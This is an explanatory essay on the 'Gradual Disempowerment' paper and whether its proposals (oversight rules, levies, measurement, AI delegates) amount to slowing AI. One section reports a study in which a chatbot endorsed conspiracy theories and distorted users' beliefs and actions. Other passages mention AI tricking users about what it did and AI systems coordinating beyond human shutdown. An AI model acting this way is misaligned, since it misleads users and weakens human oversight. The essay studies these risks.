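# What the authors of "Gradual Disempowerment" propose, and whether it amounts to slowing AI

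## What are the proposals meant to prevent, and what would count as slowing AI?

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human labour and thinking in them. The name comes from a paper that Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud released in January 2025. The paper describes a future in which AI improves by increments and each system does what its owner tells it to do, yet people still end up with little say over the institutions that govern their lives. This could happen without the sudden event central to most earlier accounts of AI catastrophe, in which AI systems escape human control and seize power.

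The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main academic meetings, published the paper in July 2025 under a new title, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. It appeared as a position paper, which argues for a view instead of reporting a result. In this version, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reworded the abstract slightly and kept the argument. Neither the abstract nor the accompanying lay summary includes different remedies. The proposals fall into four groups: measuring human influence, limiting AI's influence, strengthening human influence, and research on keeping a whole society in line with human values.

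### How people could lose influence without a takeover

"Alignment" in AI research usually means getting an AI system to do what its designers intend. Kulveit and colleagues apply the word to societal systems, such as economies, cultures and states, and ask why these serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people influence them explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy. The other is implicit alignment, the tendency of societal systems to serve people because they need people's work and cooperation. A factory owner with no interest in education still wants workers who can read, and a government indifferent to its citizens' comfort still depends on them to pay taxes, staff ministries and serve in the army.

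Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, mostly emphasises the implicit part. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in August 2025, he called human control over states already very weak. But he said that "life can only get so bad when you're needed", pointing out that even the North Korean government has to feed its farmers and soldiers.

Duvenaud's evidence for this is historical. He thinks Canadian public health officials would have liked longer lockdowns during Covid-19, but the government cut them short because it needed people to keep the economy running. In the summer of the interview, New Brunswick banned walks in the woods for fear of forest fires but let industrial activity continue. He also cites political scientist Allan Dafoe's account of why Prussia began to educate its population in the eighteenth century. Musket armies had become more effective than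 knights and poorly armed peasants, and they needed soldiers with some schooling. The elites disliked this but gave way. If ordinary people gained standing because they became useful, they might lose it when they are no longer useful. Each of these episodes has other possible explanations (voters were tired of lockdowns too), and Duvenaud offers the Prussian story only as "maybe evidence" that the process can happen in reverse.

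AI would remove the need for human workers. Economists usually reply that the amount of work is not fixed and that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, so some wage exists at which it pays to hire them. Duvenaud accepts this in principle, but answers that hiring a person brings supervision, mistakes and delay on top of the wage. Even if it were legal, nobody would want to employ twelve-year-olds at a dollar an hour. Wiblin went further, saying that in an office that AI systems run at their own speed, a human colleague could have negative value, because the systems would have to wait for the human and then correct the errors.

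Countries that depend on oil revenue show most clearly what this does to a state. A government funded by oil depends less on its people's work, so it has less reason to keep them productive or content. Duvenaud calls Saudi Arabia the closest present-day analogue. He says that oil supplies most of the government's wealth there, and that a well-connected class holds make-work jobs but has very little room for politics, since anyone who causes trouble is likely to lose at least their job.

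If AI took the place of oil, a few companies would use AI systems to produce most of what the country makes, the government would tax their profits, and citizens would live on a payment from the treasury. According to the lay summary to *Position*, such a state would have "little incentive to ensure citizens' representation". Duvenaud expects the payment itself to make politics more bitter. If a state grant is everyone's only income, the way to get richer is to campaign for a bigger share of it, and people will have a great deal of free time for campaigning. That pressure gives the government a motive to restrict protest. Restrictions would lead to lost work today, but not in a state funded by AI.

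Oil states differ, though, so the comparison does not settle the matter. Duvenaud cites Norway as a good outcome, where a strong democratic government was able to commit, at least for the short and medium term, to sharing the wealth. So a state that can earn its income without workers does not necessarily become an autocracy. But even an oil state needs soldiers, police and engineers, and sufficiently capable AI could take over those jobs too. The oil comparison may therefore understate the danger for countries with weak institutions, while Norway gives some reason to think that institutions built beforehand can survive.

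"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that competition would drive people to let AI replace them. A hospital that gives an operation to a human surgeon when a machine does it more safily will look reckless, even if its managers prefer human surgeons. Firms that keep people in the loop lose business to firms that don't. Governments face the same pressure. If one AI-funded state spends heavily on its idle citizens while its neighbour spends the money on growth and arms, the neighbour pulls ahead.

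The strength of that last pressure is an important open question. Wiblin doubted that rivalry between countries would be fierce enough to force a president to take away people's rights. Researchers also disagree about the theory. At a workshop that Duvenaud helped organise in 2025, one speaker argued that competition between states limits what they can spend on their citizens' welfare. Another participant replied with a game-theoretic model in which two rival powers reach a stable balance and still spend a lot on welfare. The model covers only the special case of two powers, but it shows that rivalry does not always use up the surplus.

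Finally, "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that losses in one system spread to the others, in reply to readers who expect some other institution to step in. People might use the state or public opinion to protect human jobs. But the companies that gain from replacing workers can spend money on lobbying and persuasion, and every success brings them more money. In the AI-funded state, they also supply the treasury's income, which gives ministers a reason to listen to them. The state may also acquire AI tools for influencing what its citizens believe, which would make it harder for them to organise.

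Culture is the least developed part of the argument, and Duvenaud credits Kulveit with it. Duvenaud's own example is GPT-4o, a chatbot model that OpenAI tried to retire in 2025 when it introduced GPT-5. So many users were attached to the old model that OpenAI could not ignore their outcry. Duvenaud concedes that this was not disempowerment, since people wanted the model and got it. He takes it as an early sign that humans will themselves press for resources to go to AI systems.

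A more fundamental objection is that if humans own the AI systems, the profits will flow to humans, who would be richer than ever. Duvenaud answers with the example of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which owned the land and had political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Legal ownership of an economy that one neither works in nor understands may prove similarly fragile. He admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for how people would fail to keep even a small rent forever, and this is the weakest part of the argument. The case that ordinary people would lose bargaining power is considerably stronger than the case that everybody would, including shareholders.

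The other objection is that loyal AI advisers would warn people in time. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope, but he sees two obstacles. People can all foresee a disaster and still fail to coordinate against it, as with a world war. Governments may also not allow citizens to have AI that is fully on their side, since such an AI would be good at organising against the government.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios that takes Kulveit and colleagues as one of its two main cases, notes that such accounts assume, openly or tacitly, that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. Interrupting that progress would therefore remove a premise of the argument, whether or not the rest held.

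If the argument is right, the disempowerment could be permanent and worldwide, and the authors think it could plausibly end in human extinction or something comparable. They do not claim to know how to prevent it, and they write in the lay summary to *Position* that "no one has a concrete plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment". Their proposals are partial measures, and they do not predict that these will succeed.

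### Slowing what?

The same sentence of the lay summary describes the paper as offering "some proposals for slowing or averting this process". "This process" is disempowerment, though a hurried reader could take the phrase as a call to slow AI. Duvenaud's question in the interview, "how do we actually slow that process down", could be misread the same way. He is talking about runaway competition that destroys whatever people value but cannot make competitive.

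A society could slow disempowerment without slowing AI. In Duvenaud's account of Norway, the government the country already had protected its citizens, and the explanation doesn't depend on how fast Norway pumped its oil. A society could also slow AI and do little about disempowerment, if it spent the extra years without changing its institutions. Whether the authors' proposals amount to slowing AI therefore has to be judged separately for each proposal, and it depends on what "slowing" means. The authors do not sort their proposals by effect on the pace of AI, so the four categories used below are not theirs. Driverless taxis can illustrate all four.

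Slowing development means deliberately delaying or stopping the creation of more capable AI. For example, a government could forbid companies to build better driving software for three years. Self-driving taxis already on the road could keep operating, and companies could add more of them. In terms of the argument, the ban would delay the point when machines no longer need people, but it would not protect the jobs that existing machines can already do.

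Slowing adoption means deliberately limiting how quickly or widely firms, states and individuals use existing AI. For example, a city might issue only a hundred driverless taxi permits a year even though the software is ready. Laboratories could still improve their systems at full speed, although a smaller market might leave them with less money to do so. Competitive pressure is strongest here, because a city or firm that holds back puts itself at a disadvantage to its rivals. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise voters that AI will not take their jobs and then to find that they lack "viable policy levers to actually slow automation". This is a forecast of what governments will be able to do, and it does not establish whether he would want them to slow automation.

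A reserved role is a decision, job or right that a rule keeps for humans, however capable AI becomes. For example, the city might require a human adult in charge of every school bus, even if the software has a perfect record. Like the permit quota, this rule keeps AI out of some vehicles, so it does restrict adoption in one place. But the quota only sets the pace of adoption, and the city can raise it each year until it no longer limits anything. Better software gives no reason to drop the bus rule, because the rule never depended on the software being bad. The bus rule also leaves the rest of the city free to automate as quickly as it likes. In the AI-funded state, a rule that only human citizens may vote would be a reserved role, and it could coexist with an economy that has hardly any human workers.

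Redirection means changing what kind of AI companies build, or what people use it for, without aiming to change the pace. The city might spend its transport budget on software that warns a human driver of danger rather than on software that replaces the driver. Engineers would work as hard as before, but on different software. If the warning software makes human drivers more valuable, it directly supports implicit alignment, because the transport system still needs them.

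Many measures delay AI somewhat without anybody wanting the delay, so the categories need to separate measures whose purpose is delay from those that cause it as a side effect. The test is whether a measure's supporters would be content to reach their goal with no delay at all. For example, a city might require a year of supervised driving before it licenses a driverless taxi. If officials want to find out whether the cars are safe, the delay is a side effect, because they would gladly accept a reliable test that took an afternoon. If they want to give cab drivers a year to find other work, the delay is the purpose, because an afternoon test would not give the drivers that time.

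The test has two limits. Supporters of the same rule can have different reasons for it, so the test has to be applied to people as well as to rules. This matters here because the paper's six authors have since spoken for themselves. Knowing the intent behind a rule also doesn't show how much delay it causes. A city whose honest safety test happens to take five years holds back driverless taxis far longer than one that openly postpones them for twelve months.

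## Do the paper's limits on AI amount to slowing its adoption?

Of the four groups of proposals, the limits on AI look most like an attempt to slow it down. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) suggests five such limits. Regulators would require human oversight of critical decisions, limit AI's autonomy in particular domains, and restrict AI systems' ability to own assets or take part in markets. Governments would tax AI revenue progressively to redistribute income and subsidise human work in key sectors. Cultural norms would discourage AI that acts too independently or that nobody can hold to account.

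The limits on this list concern what people do with AI once it exists. None would stop a laboratory from training a more capable model, so they differ from a call to halt AI development. Some would slow adoption on purpose. Most would keep something for humans and slow adoption only as a side effect, though that effect could be large.

### Keeping decisions and property in human hands

A human oversight requirement creates a reserved role if a person has to make the decision. Suppose an AI system ranks patients for a donated kidney and a doctor must choose the recipient. Supporters of this rule want a person to be responsible for the choice. The delay is a side effect, and they would be happy if the doctor took no longer than the software.

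Requiring human oversight may still seriously delay adoption. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to run at a scale "far too fast, large and complex for humans to oversee". A firm could slow the system until its staff can follow what it does, but it would then lose much of the benefit of using AI. If staff instead approve decisions they do not understand, their oversight is only nominal. A second AI system could check the first, but the human reviewer would then depend on AI as well.

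Limits on autonomy are harder to classify, because "Gradual Disempowerment" names no domains and no end date. A country that lets AI draft court judgments but never issue them has reserved a role for humans. Banning AI judgments for five years so that lawyers have time to adjust would instead slow adoption, because delay is the purpose of the ban. A permanent limit fits the paper's aim better, since a temporary ban would only postpone the influence that the limits are meant to prevent. A permanent limit could also redirect some development, because developers who cannot sell an automated judge have more reason to build a good research assistant for human judges.

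A ban on AI systems owning assets would reserve a right for humans but barely affect adoption. A company could automate every job while its human shareholders kept owning the machines and the profits. The ban targets a later stage, when AI systems might hold their own wealth and outbid people for land and energy. Duvenaud expects people to keep testing any such boundary. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he predicted at least one attempt a month to give an AI a bitcoin wallet and send it off to make money, and he doubted that the most productive members of an economy would go without legal personhood forever. Restricting AI's participation in markets goes further than restricting ownership, because software already does a good deal of trading and a strict version would remove systems that banks and funds use today.

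Norms can limit AI without a regulator. Patients slow adoption if they insist on a human therapist, but redirect it if they accept an AI therapist as long as a named clinician answers for it. Kulveit and colleagues seem to have mostly the second kind of norm in mind, since they object only to AI that is "overly autonomous or insufficiently accountable". But norms are fragile. They point out that some people are already trying to reduce the stigma around romantic relationships with AI, and that avoiding AI gets harder as more of social life runs through it. Duvenaud expects the defenders of human values to look like reactionaries on the wrong side of history. Governments could back the norms with law, but "Gradual Disempowerment" warns that this would give governments more power over what people say and believe.

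### What a tax and a subsidy would do

The tax is meant to fund redistribution and to subsidise human work. Redistribution doesn't require slower adoption, since a government that taxes AI revenue collects more if firms adopt AI faster. But the subsidy only works if employers choose people where they would otherwise have chosen AI, so its purpose is to hold back adoption in the subsidised sectors.

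In an example with invented numbers, a task costs an employer $100 if a person does it and $40 if an AI system does. The government puts a $30 levy on each automated task, and then adds a $35 subsidy for each task that a person does. Later, AI improves and its cost falls to $10.

| Situation | Employer's cost with a person | Employer's cost with AI | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | $100 | $40 | AI |
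| Levy only | $100 | $70 | AI |
| Levy and subsidy | $65 | $70 | Person |
| Levy and subsidy, after AI's cost falls to $10 | $65 | $40 | AI |

The levy alone raises money but leaves the work with AI. The person keeps the job only while the levy and subsidy together exceed the gap between what the person and the AI would cost without them. At first that gap is $60, and the two measures total $65, just enough to cover it. When AI's cost falls to $10, the gap grows to $90, and the government has to add more than $25 per task to make the person cheaper than AI again.

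Funding the subsidy is also a problem, because where the policy works, employers don't use AI and so pay no levy. The money has to come from tasks that firms have automated, and at these rates the levy on seven automated tasks funds the subsidy for six human ones. A government that finances human work this way needs plenty of automation elsewhere, so it cannot want to slow adoption across the whole economy.

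How much a real tax would slow AI adoption depends on its design and on existing law. A tax on AI companies' profits might hardly change the price of automated work, while a levy on each task changes it directly. Kulveit and colleagues observe that employers who hire people must pay social contributions and comply with minimum wages and safety rules, and that AI brings few equivalent costs. Part of the $60 gap could therefore come from taxes and rules that apply only to human workers. A levy that only offset this difference would put human workers and AI on equal terms, and it would be odd to call that slowing AI.

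### Why the authors call the limits stopgaps

Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI influence to "serve mostly as stopgaps", because such limits mean giving up something valuable, and the greater that loss, the more people gain by getting round them. A company may hand authority to AI regardless of what the law formally says.

In the illustration, the temptation to cheat grows as AI gets cheaper. With both measures in place, an honest employer pays $65 for human work. An employer who secretly used AI and evaded the levy would pay $40, saving $25. If AI's cost falls to $10 and the government doubles the levy to $60 to keep the person in work, the honest employer still pays $65, but the cheat pays $10 and saves $55. If the cheat also passed off the AI's work as a person's and claimed the subsidy, the saving would rise to $90. So a government that keeps up with improving AI has to spend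 more on enforcement as well as on the policy itself.

Some firms could avoid the levy legally by moving the work abroad. Kulveit and colleagues fear that if only some countries hold back, the strongest economies will belong to the states whose people have the least influence. The limits therefore depend on international coordination, under pressures that they expect to increase. Duvenaud sees no stable good outcomes without strong global coordination, but this frightens him too, because a mistake at that level could become permanent. Agreement between countries would also not solve everything. Douglas has objected to reducing the paper to a story about competition, since a technology can make people self-destructive without giving anybody a competitive advantage.

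If the limits are stopgaps, reserving a role for humans is harder to distinguish from slowing adoption. "Gradual Disempowerment" expresses the hope that limits will be intermediate steps towards something more robust, so even a nominally permanent rule would mostly be a way to buy time. The aim is to postpone disempowerment, but a rule that keeps AI out of a ministry for ten years also delays its adoption there.

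Even if redistribution were better enforced, citizens would rely on the government for income, as in an oil state, and this would give the government economic leverage over them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because people protected by the state from an economy that no longer depends on them must then trust a state that depends on them less and less.

The subsidy keeps people working but doesn't solve this problem, because implicit alignment depends on the state needing their work. The government is paying for a person to do what AI could do more cheaply, so it would be richer if the job disappeared. Subsidised work is therefore more like Saudi Arabia's make-work jobs than service in a Prussian musket army, which the state needed.

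Reserving a job for humans can work better when the person doing it is able to refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues note that soldiers and police can decline to carry out certain orders, which restrains a government even if machines would do the job for less. The choice of which jobs a society protects may therefore matter more than the number it protects.

### Whether governments could keep the limits in place

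Writing about this kind of regulation in 2025, Douglas said that red tape against gradual disempowerment is "basically doomed in the long term" and also "pretty crucial in the short term". The illustration is consistent with both judgements, because at the original rates the person stays cheaper only while AI costs more than $35, but a society could do a lot in those years. Douglas added that everything depends on finding barriers that are both useful and feasible, which is one reason he wants indicators that regulators could use to decide when to act. He also left open a question about slowing adoption, namely whether society could keep operating at "human speed" for an appreciable time once AI is as capable as people.

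The subsidy could stop being useful sooner than prices alone suggest, because people act on what they expect. Kulveit and colleagues predict that firms and individuals will invest less in human skills as soon as a task looks likely to be automated. A student who expects the subsidy to fail in five years has little reason to spend three years training for the job.

Duvenaud is more pessimistic than Douglas about what governments will achieve. He expects politicians to lack the means to slow automation or preserve human oversight. He predicts that they will promise to keep humans in the loop, but competition will keep them from putting the policies into effect, and voters will then try the next candidate with the same result. He also thinks that when governments consider a matter important enough, they avoid asking voters about it, and he gives the example of nuclear weapons, which were built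 without a referendum.

Taken literally, the claim about means is too strong, since governments routinely levy taxes and pay subsidies. Duvenaud's argument is better read as a claim that such measures will cost more than a government under competitive pressure can bear. It then depends on that pressure being strong, which Wiblin doubted. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Douglas's hopes for the short term, because if leaders abandon oversight rules as soon as they become expensive, red tape may not last long enough to be crucial.

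### A partial test: Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU already has a law close to the first limit that "Gradual Disempowerment" lists. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The National Law Review's list of high-risk systems includes AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The human overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret and overrule its output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. Oversight must increase with the system's risk and autonomy.

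Article 14's stated aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A company that met the standard quickly would satisfy the law, so any delay is a side effect. In most cases the article doesn't require a person to make each decision. Someone must be able to overrule the system, but there is no limit on how many automated decisions one person may oversee.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where users may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities from this requirement where they consider it disproportionate. If officials who can refuse an order restrain the state, these authorities should be among the last to have fewer of them.

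Companies do not have to comply yet. The duty was due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but six days before that date the European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect and moved the start to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the duty now starts on 2 August 2028. The legislators said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that keeping the old date risked a significant rise in costs.

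Systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt from the duty until their makers significantly change the design, and companies may keep selling copies of the same model. Only systems intended for public authorities must comply by a final deadline, August 2030, even if their design stays the same. This gives a company with a nearly finished product a reason to launch it early, so the rule could slightly speed up adoption, although AI products change often and the exemption may not last long.

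This is thin evidence for Duvenaud's view. Legislators did promise human oversight and then postpone it when it became expensive, by sixteen months for stand-alone systems. But late standards are an ordinary reason for delay, and the National Law Review warned companies not to mistake the amendment for a broad pause on AI regulation. Article 14 also wasn't meant to protect jobs, so its postponement shows little about what would happen to a government that seriously tried to slow automation.

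The amending law also adds a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The same legislators outlawed one use of AI while postponing a costlier duty that covers many uses. These decisions fit the expectation in "Gradual Disempowerment" that limits hold up best where they sacrifice little of value, though two decisions can't prove it.

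If Douglas is right that red tape is most useful in the short term, the EU's postponement gives up some of the time when it would have helped. Employers and public agencies can install high-risk systems throughout 2027 without meeting the oversight duty. By the time their staff have a stop button, some of these organisations may no longer employ anyone who could do the work without the system.

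## Can measurement, stronger institutions and better tools work without slowing AI?

Kulveit and colleagues also want to measure human influence, strengthen it, and study how to keep a whole society aligned with human values. Most of this work could proceed at any pace of AI progress, and some of it would go better if people adopted certain AI tools sooner. It is less clear whether the work could succeed in time.

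### Measuring who has influence

The paper suggests indicators for the economy, culture and politics. Economists could track AI's share of GDP and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. Other researchers could estimate what share of popular content humans still make, or measure the complexity of laws over time, since people have little say over rules they cannot understand.

These figures would show how far AI has spread, but AI can spread without people losing influence. The online post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that if everyone used AI to write all their code, they might simply be getting more done. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud said that "good empowerment looks a lot like bad disempowerment". He had suggested tracking sexually transmitted diseases, because a steep fall might mean that people had retreated into virtual reality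 and stopped meeting each other. But better public health could produce the same fall.

Indicators also become less reliable once money depends on them. Suppose a law guarantees humans a tenth of GDP. Duvenaud expects that human-AI hybrids would then campaign to count as human. If they succeeded, the official human share could stay the same while ordinary people's share shrank.

Direct tests of influence may work better than adoption figures. *A few quick thoughts* suggests sending human overseers examples they should flag and seeing whether they do. A hospital could run this test, without delaying its use of AI, to learn whether its doctors check the software's advice or just approve it. The test could still lead to delay if the doctors did badly and the hospital withdrew the software.

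In August 2025, Turan, who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, was working with Kulveit and others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. They wanted to turn vague claims about lost influence into concrete questions to which experts and skilled forecasters could assign probabilities. Duvenaud, who was not much involved, thought the hard part was defining what it means for a group to want something and be unable to get it. As of December 2026, there seems to be no published version of the index. The website *Tracking AI Influence* gathers indicators and news about gradual disempowerment, but it tracks AI's influence over society, so its figures need the same careful interpretation as other adoption data.

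### Disempowerment in chatbot conversations

Two of the six authors, Douglas and Duvenaud, have helped to measure something narrower. They supervised and helped to write *Who's in Charge?* (2026), in which Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic.

In the study, people are "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. One example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince them that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic needs above wildlife when they care more about wildlife, or draft a public comment that misstates their position.

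A transcript rarely shows what a user values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, more than 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's grade, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

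About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) showed severe potential for false beliefs. The severe rates for value judgements and actions were lower, but still above one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which accounted for about 40% of use.

The researchers also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually happened. They found evidence that it had affected users' beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and their actions in 0.018%. Some users had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Others had sent Claude's drafts to partners or relatives and regretted it. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret a message may never return to tell the chatbot.

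In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not identify the cause, and who leaves ratings may have changed. Users gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than average. This suggests how people could give up influence willingly, because a company that trains its chatbot to please users may end up encouraging them to defer to it. The evidence that training has this effect is weaker. The researchers tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers in training, and its scores neither favored nor penalized disempowering answers much.

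*Who's in Charge?* cannot show whether people are losing influence over society, because it covers one company's chatbot, one conversation at a time, and deliberately leaves wealth and political power out of its definition of empowerment. Under this definition, a prisoner can be empowered if he understands his situation and acts on his own values within it, and so can a citizen who has no bargaining power in an AI-funded state.

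Sharma and colleagues do suggest a link between the two kinds of disempowerment. Before AI systems outcompete people, teams of humans and AI may outcompete people who work alone. If those teams' work drifts away from what their human members value, the economy and culture could drift too. This is plausible, but studying conversations with a chatbot does not test it.

### Institutions people can follow

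Kulveit and colleagues want to strengthen human influence by making democratic processes faster and more representative. This would narrow the gap between AI and government by speeding up government. With faster institutions, for instance, the EU might not have had to postpone its oversight duty. Duvenaud says nobody is against better institutions, but he thinks too few people are asking how AI could help design them, or how they would cope when citizens' work is no longer needed.

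One proposal in this group could seriously delay adoption. Kulveit and colleagues would require AI systems or their output to be highly understandable to humans, so that people can still navigate fields such as law and science on their own. Suppose an AI system drafts a tax code that would raise more money with less fraud, but a trained lawyer would need a year to understand it. Under a strict requirement, the government would have to wait until the lawyer understood it or accept a simpler code that raises less.

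The delay is a side effect, but it could keep growing. If AI systems produce increasingly complicated work while people read no faster, a permanent rule would hold back the best systems for longer each year. In a field where no human could follow the best work, the rule would block that work entirely.

The requirement would also redirect development by giving companies a reason to build systems that explain their decisions well. If such systems perform nearly as well as others, companies will lose little by following the rule. If they perform much worse, people will have the same reason to evade it as they have to evade other limits on AI.

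Regulators would also need to check that people actually understand. Sharma and colleagues found that one common way Claude risked distorting users' beliefs was by giving precise answers to questions nobody could answer precisely. A confident explanation can leave people feeling well informed when they are not. A better standard, suggested in *A few quick thoughts*, is whether people can predict important features of the system's behaviour.

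### AI that works for people

An AI delegate is an AI system that represents one person's interests in negotiation, politics or markets. Kulveit and colleagues propose delegates because people cannot keep up with AI systems on their own. For example, a tenant's delegate could negotiate a lease with the landlord's system and come back with the points the tenant needs to decide. A tenant without a delegate would have to negotiate with the landlord's system alone. So the proposal depends on AI spreading quickly, and to poor people as well as rich ones.

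In 2025 Douglas was working on related tools for collective decisions. These would use AI to provide neutral mediators, help large groups bargain, or let people prove a fact without revealing everything else they know. He expects such tools to make new kinds of government possible. He thinks perfectly efficient bargaining between loyal delegates would greatly reduce many of the dangers from AI, but not all.

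Douglas also wants developers to build AI that complements people, because he thinks the industry is aiming for agents that replace them. He suggests, among other things, benchmarks that score a person and an AI system working together, since developers compete to do well on benchmarks. But tests with human users are expensive. He also thinks it is harder to train a system to ask questions at the right moment than to train one to trick users into thinking it did what they wanted.

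Workshop Labs, a company that Duvenaud advises, planned to combine some features of a delegate and a complement. It would train a personal assistant on each customer's own data, and the customer would keep the wages this digital copy earned. Duvenaud hopes this would spread the gains from automation more widely than one central system would. He admits the advantage is temporary, because general models will eventually make the personal data worthless. He also fears that the company could speed up gradual disempowerment by helping everyone automate themselves.

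Forecasting tools are meant to help people anticipate problems. Duvenaud is most interested in forecasts of what a particular policy would lead to. He hopes a politician could justify a costly international agreement by pointing to a neutral model that everybody trusts.

He wants to test the method on the past to find out whether such forecasts deserve trust. Researchers would train a model on text up to 1930, have it predict headlines from 1940, and adjust their method until it predicted them well. They would then use the same method with a model trained on text up to 2025 to forecast 2035.

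Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, released a model for this kind of research. They trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931. As a first test, they took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and calculated how surprising each one was to the model:

surprise = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) ÷ length of the text in bytes

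If the model gives a 100-byte description a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰, for instance, the score is 1.2 bits per byte. More predictable text gets a lower score. Scores rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

This shows that later events are less familiar to the model, but not that the model can forecast. New words alone could raise the score. Duvenaud had already warned in the interview that one unexpected nickname for a president can distort such a measure.

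Some later text also got into the training data, so the model can give a few details about the Second World War and the division of Germany. Even so, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, it still describes a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as an age of steamships and railroads. Levine and colleagues planned a larger model for the summer of 2026. Their method is a promising way to test forecasts, but it has not yet produced any that a government could act on.

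### Would a loyal AI for everyone be enough?

If AI delegates worked perfectly, many of the other proposals might seem unnecessary. Everyone would have an adviser as capable as any company's or government's, and people's own abilities would in effect improve as AI did.

Duvenaud's first reply was that people can see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate. The same thing happens on a smaller scale in companies, which tend to become more bureaucratic as they age even though everyone inside can see it. Similarly, a loyal AI could truthfully tell a video maker that the long educational programmes she would rather make would attract fewer viewers than clickbait, but she would still have to choose between the two.

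One of the paper's authors says the disagreement comes down to whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve when everybody becomes smarter together. If several small states in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might agree to disarm. But each might instead try to commit its own side to a threat before the others could, and the states with weaker diplomats might refuse any deal they did not fully understand. The author was unsure of the answer, and nobody has settled it.

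Duvenaud thinks things would probably go well if everyone received a much more capable AI on the same day and asked it what to do for the good of humanity. But he expects AI to improve gradually and reach powerful people first, and he expects competition to keep most of them working for their own interests.

Duvenaud's other reply was that governments may deny citizens fully loyal AI. Almost everyone agrees that AI should refuse to help build a bomb, but it is harder to say whether it should help organise a very effective protest against the government. He expects states to keep obedient systems for themselves and leave civilians with "hobbled" ones. He is very worried about biological weapons, but he also expects governments to use the threat to justify excessive control.

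This reply is the more convincing of the two because it depends only on governments protecting themselves, as they have often done. It also concerns something people could change. Duvenaud suggests that AI may be truly loyal to its users only when they physically own it, so he is more supportive of openly available models. He would be "over the moon" if someone found a technical way to give everybody such a model while preventing its use for terrorism.

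Duvenaud concedes that AI systems will find coordination tools easier to use than humans will, which weakens the case for building them. A system for making and enforcing agreements at high speed could help two countries end an arms race, but it could also help AI systems organise among themselves in ways that people would struggle to shut down. He says he would "probably" still favour developing the tools faster.

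### What needs speed and what needs time

Building complementary AI would redirect development, as would training chatbots to serve users' long-term interests, which Sharma and colleagues recommend. Developers could do both without slowing down. AI delegates, forecasting models and bargaining tools need some AI to be adopted faster, and probably developed faster too. A general halt to AI development would delay these tools.

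The paper's most ambitious proposal is research on ecosystem alignment, its name for keeping a whole society of humans and AI systems in line with human values. Most alignment research is about individual AI systems, and research on institutions has mostly been about humans. Kulveit and colleagues want a theory that covers both humans and AI systems, drawing on fields such as ecology and institutional economics. They acknowledge that no one has yet convincingly described a society in which very capable AI does much of the work and people keep real influence.

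Douglas argues that more democracy would not be enough, because the society people shape also shapes what they want, and they sometimes vote against their own long-term interests. He wants a formal theory that could explain, for example, why the US constitution does not lead to centralised power. His best guess is that people will have to wait for early, well-aligned general AI systems to work out such a theory. He warns that the theory could set off a scramble for power, so he hopes it comes while humans still have a good deal of influence.

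If he is right, ecosystem alignment needs capable AI as well as time. Stopping AI too early would deprive researchers of the help they are waiting for, while developing it too fast would leave them little time to use that help. Duvenaud describes a similar race. People coordinate badly now, while they still have influence, and may have less influence by the time they get better tools for coordination. A slowdown that delayed the tools as much as the replacement of workers would not by itself change which came first. Adopting the tools quickly while slowing the adoption of AI that replaces people might change the order.

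Democratic reform depends less on future AI. Legislators could start on it with existing methods, but elections, negotiations and constitutional amendments take years. A slowdown would help it more directly than any other proposal in these groups.

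## Do any of the authors want AI development itself slowed or stopped?

One of the six authors, David Krueger, wants an indefinite, worldwide halt to the development of more powerful AI, and he has founded an organisation to campaign for it. "Gradual Disempowerment", which he co-wrote, does not propose a pause.

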